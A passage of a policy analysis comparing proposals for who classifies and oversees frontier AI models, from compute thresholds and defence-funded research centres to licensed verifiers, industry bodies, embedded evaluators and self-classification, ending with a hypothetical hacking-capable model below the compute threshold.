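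The Federation of American Scientists memo puts the cost at roughly $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, for an initial 15 to 30 evaluations a year. The running cost per model would therefore be between:

$20 million / 30 ≈ $0.7 million and $50 million / 15 ≈ $3.3 million

By a rough estimate, the work would take 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1 per cent of the 6,053 that Congress allows the Defense Department to buy from such centres each year. Even 58 staff-years would cost little compared with training a leading model.

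The order does not say who qualifies as a "trusted partner" with early access to covered models, so officials could favour companies they already know. Liu's second recommendation is that NIST, the federal standards agency, publish criteria after public comment. A partner might have to show that it protects critical infrastructure, can keep the model secure and will log its use. Being a customer of the developer would not be enough. Liu wanted the criteria in place before officials chose any partners, but they had been clearing partners since June.

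The weak point is that the centres would not be fully independent of the government, since the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pay them. Liu concedes that they are "not perfectly insulated" but reasonably considers them a significant improvement on the present arrangement. A bigger problem is that the director could overrule a centre's report without anyone outside the government finding out. Requiring the director to explain each such decision to a congressional committee with security clearance would help, without revealing any test questions.

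The Federation of American Scientists has also proposed a civilian centre of the same type, sponsored by the Commerce Department, in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. If this centre did the testing, its funding would not come from the department that includes the NSA.

### Licensed private verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield propose a market for regulation. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators, which would compete to sell their services to AI companies. The private regulators would write the detailed rules and apply them. They could compete on price or method, but not on how well they meet the public goals. Clark and Hadfield's later *Regulatory Markets* (2023) accepts that such markets will not work in all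 circumstances.

California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* presents a similar, later federal plan, in which "independent verification organizations" would audit whether large developers' safety practices are real and effective.

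Developers may choose the most lenient verifier, as factories in Gujarat apparently did with their auditors. Supporters rely on the government to take away bad verifiers' licences. Dean Ball has proposed a voluntary scheme of this kind, and *Liability for misuse of models* describes how the authorising body would oversee the verifiers through periodic licence reviews and extra checks. But officials can't spot a bad verifier without some of the expertise that the market was meant to supply. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht supports Ball's general vision but sees limits when AI becomes transformative or governments treat it as a security matter.

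Anthropic proposes a stronger remedy for what it calls "evaluator shopping". An agency would rate evaluators and could assign the best ones to developers at random, paid from a common fund. This would remove most of the evaluators' incentive to be lenient and most of their competition for customers, so the system would be closer to a public inspection service with private staff.

Google prefers a single industry body. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, says it would have industry backing and federal oversight, set safety standards, and verify independent, voluntary audits. Frazier and Walker (2026), in *Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI*, compare it to FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. According to New Project Media's *Google white paper outlines regulatory path for AI energy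 infrastructure*, developers would at first follow their own frameworks, and auditors would check their procedures each year and report confidentially.

Industry would fund this body and run it with independent members. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* objects that Google "is helping define what counts as an AI problem". Google can reply that the body could afford specialists whom government salaries do not attract, and that a federal agency would supervise it. The value of that supervision depends on whether the agency can reject a standard. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, reported that the White House was also considering regulators run by industry in early September.

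### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked governments to make other leading AI companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, as Anthropic has promised to do. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, adds that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish what they found.

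This plan gives outsiders much better evidence but no power to change a model's tier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei partly answers this, since he does not want companies to have the final say. In June he wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

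Under Anthropic's June framework, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. An agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases if the report or review was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. In one version, the agency could not act on its own view of the risk and would have to ask a court for any penalty.

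These limits protect developers from an official with a grudge, which matters after the June order against Anthropic. But they also mean that if a qualified evaluator with good access wrongly found a model safe, and the developer agreed, the agency could do nothing, even if its own staff had found the danger. It would be safer to let the agency commission a second evaluation and act on the result.

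In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed legislation that would add speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development.

### Leaving the decision with developers

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds that each company should ensure its own technology is safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Stanciuc had described Meta in June as the last major American developer outside federal review (*The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, 2026).

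Trump has mostly taken the same approach. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord goes beyond pure self-classification because it includes external audits. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding. The following month Trump set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of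 February 2027.

Disclosure lets outsiders criticise a rating, and a company that cares about its reputation may listen. But without a binding rule, a company can revise its thresholds or stop publishing.

### Comparing the proposals

The first table shows who would hold four of the five powers, and the second includes the fifth, appeals. "Open" means that legislators would still have to decide.

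| Proposal | Writes the criteria | Produces the evidence | Applies the criteria | Sets the obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, then tests | Legislature or regulator | Developer, then testers | Regulator | Legislature or regulator |
| Large developers | Legislature | Developer | Regulator | Legislature |
| CAISI tests (OpenAI) | Congress and CAISI | CAISI and certified assessors | Open. The developer decides on release | Congress |
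| Research centres (Liu) | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Research centre | NSA director | Executive branch, on a voluntary basis |
| Licensed verifiers | Government sets outcomes, verifiers write rules | Verifier | Verifier | Government and verifier |
| Industry body (Google) | Developer at first, then the industry body | Developer and auditors | Developer, with audits | Industry body |
| Independent evaluators (Anthropic) | Congress, with yearly agency review | Developer and evaluator | Both assess risk. The agency acts on violations | Congress |
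| Self-classification | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |

| Proposal | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Openness | Appeal | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, then tests | Needed only for the tests | Good if someone checks the compute | Fast above the line | Public threshold | Open | Low for most models |
| Large developers | Little needed to decide who is covered | Good | Fast | Public threshold | Open | Low |
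| CAISI tests | CAISI must build it | Fair, but companies help design the methods | Deadline set by law | Developer publishes findings | Open, but CAISI cannot block a release | Taxpayers fund CAISI |
| Research centres | High in cybersecurity | Good from developers, weak from the Defense Department | About 30 days | Secret | None proposed | $20–50 million a year |
| Licensed verifiers | Could be high | Weak if developers choose | Could be fast | Depends on the licence | Open | Developers pay |
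| Industry body | Could be high | Mixed | Slow while audits are annual | Confidential reports | Open | Industry pays |
| Independent evaluators | High, but few exist | Fair, or good with random assignment | Reports every six months | Evaluator publishes a review | Courts | Developers or a common fund |
| Self-classification | Highest | None | Immediate | Developer chooses | None outside the company | Lowest |

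### A dangerous model below the compute threshold

Suppose a company trains a closed model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, rates its hacking ability as ordinary and puts it on sale. A month later, an outside security lab finds that the model can break into well-protected networks on its own.

If compute were the only filter, no regulator would have to act, because the model is below both the EU's threshold and California's. The Commission could still designate it under the AI Act's other criteria, but has no deadline for doing so. If the law covered large developers instead, a large company would already have duties and the regulator could demand an explanation the same day, but a small company would have no duties.

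OpenAI's plan would probably leave the decision with the company. CAISI would test only the most capable models, so the company's low rating might have kept this model from being tested. If CAISI tested it and confirmed the danger, CAISI could only recommend safeguards.

The federal benchmark measures hacking directly, so compute would not matter to Liu's research centres. But the process starts only when a developer volunteers a model, and a company that considers its model ordinary has little reason to do so. If it did, the government could have an answer in about a month. Officials unwilling to wait could use export controls, which took Anthropic's models offline almost immediately in June.

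A licensed verifier might order changes within days. It would be slower if it had already approved the model, because it would have to admit a mistake to a paying client and to the government that licensed it. At first, Google's industry body could take up to a year because it would wait for the next annual audit, and the auditors might then find that the company had followed its procedures.

Anthropic's framework would apply only if the developer also trained larger models and met the revenue or spending test. The developer's next risk report would then have to cover every model it sold. Because reports are due every six months, a danger discovered at a random time would take three months on average to appear in one. Even then, it is unclear whether the agency could act, because its powers apply to "covered" models and the framework does not say whether a small model from a covered developer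 counts as one. An embedded evaluator might have found the danger before release and could have published it, but could not have stopped the sale.

Under self-classification, the company could withdraw the model within hours if it believed the laboratory. If the company didn't believe it, the laboratory could only publish its findings and hope that customers or journalists noticed, and publishing too much detail would help attackers. None of the other plans clearly gives the laboratory a right to demand a decision from a public authority by a fixed date.
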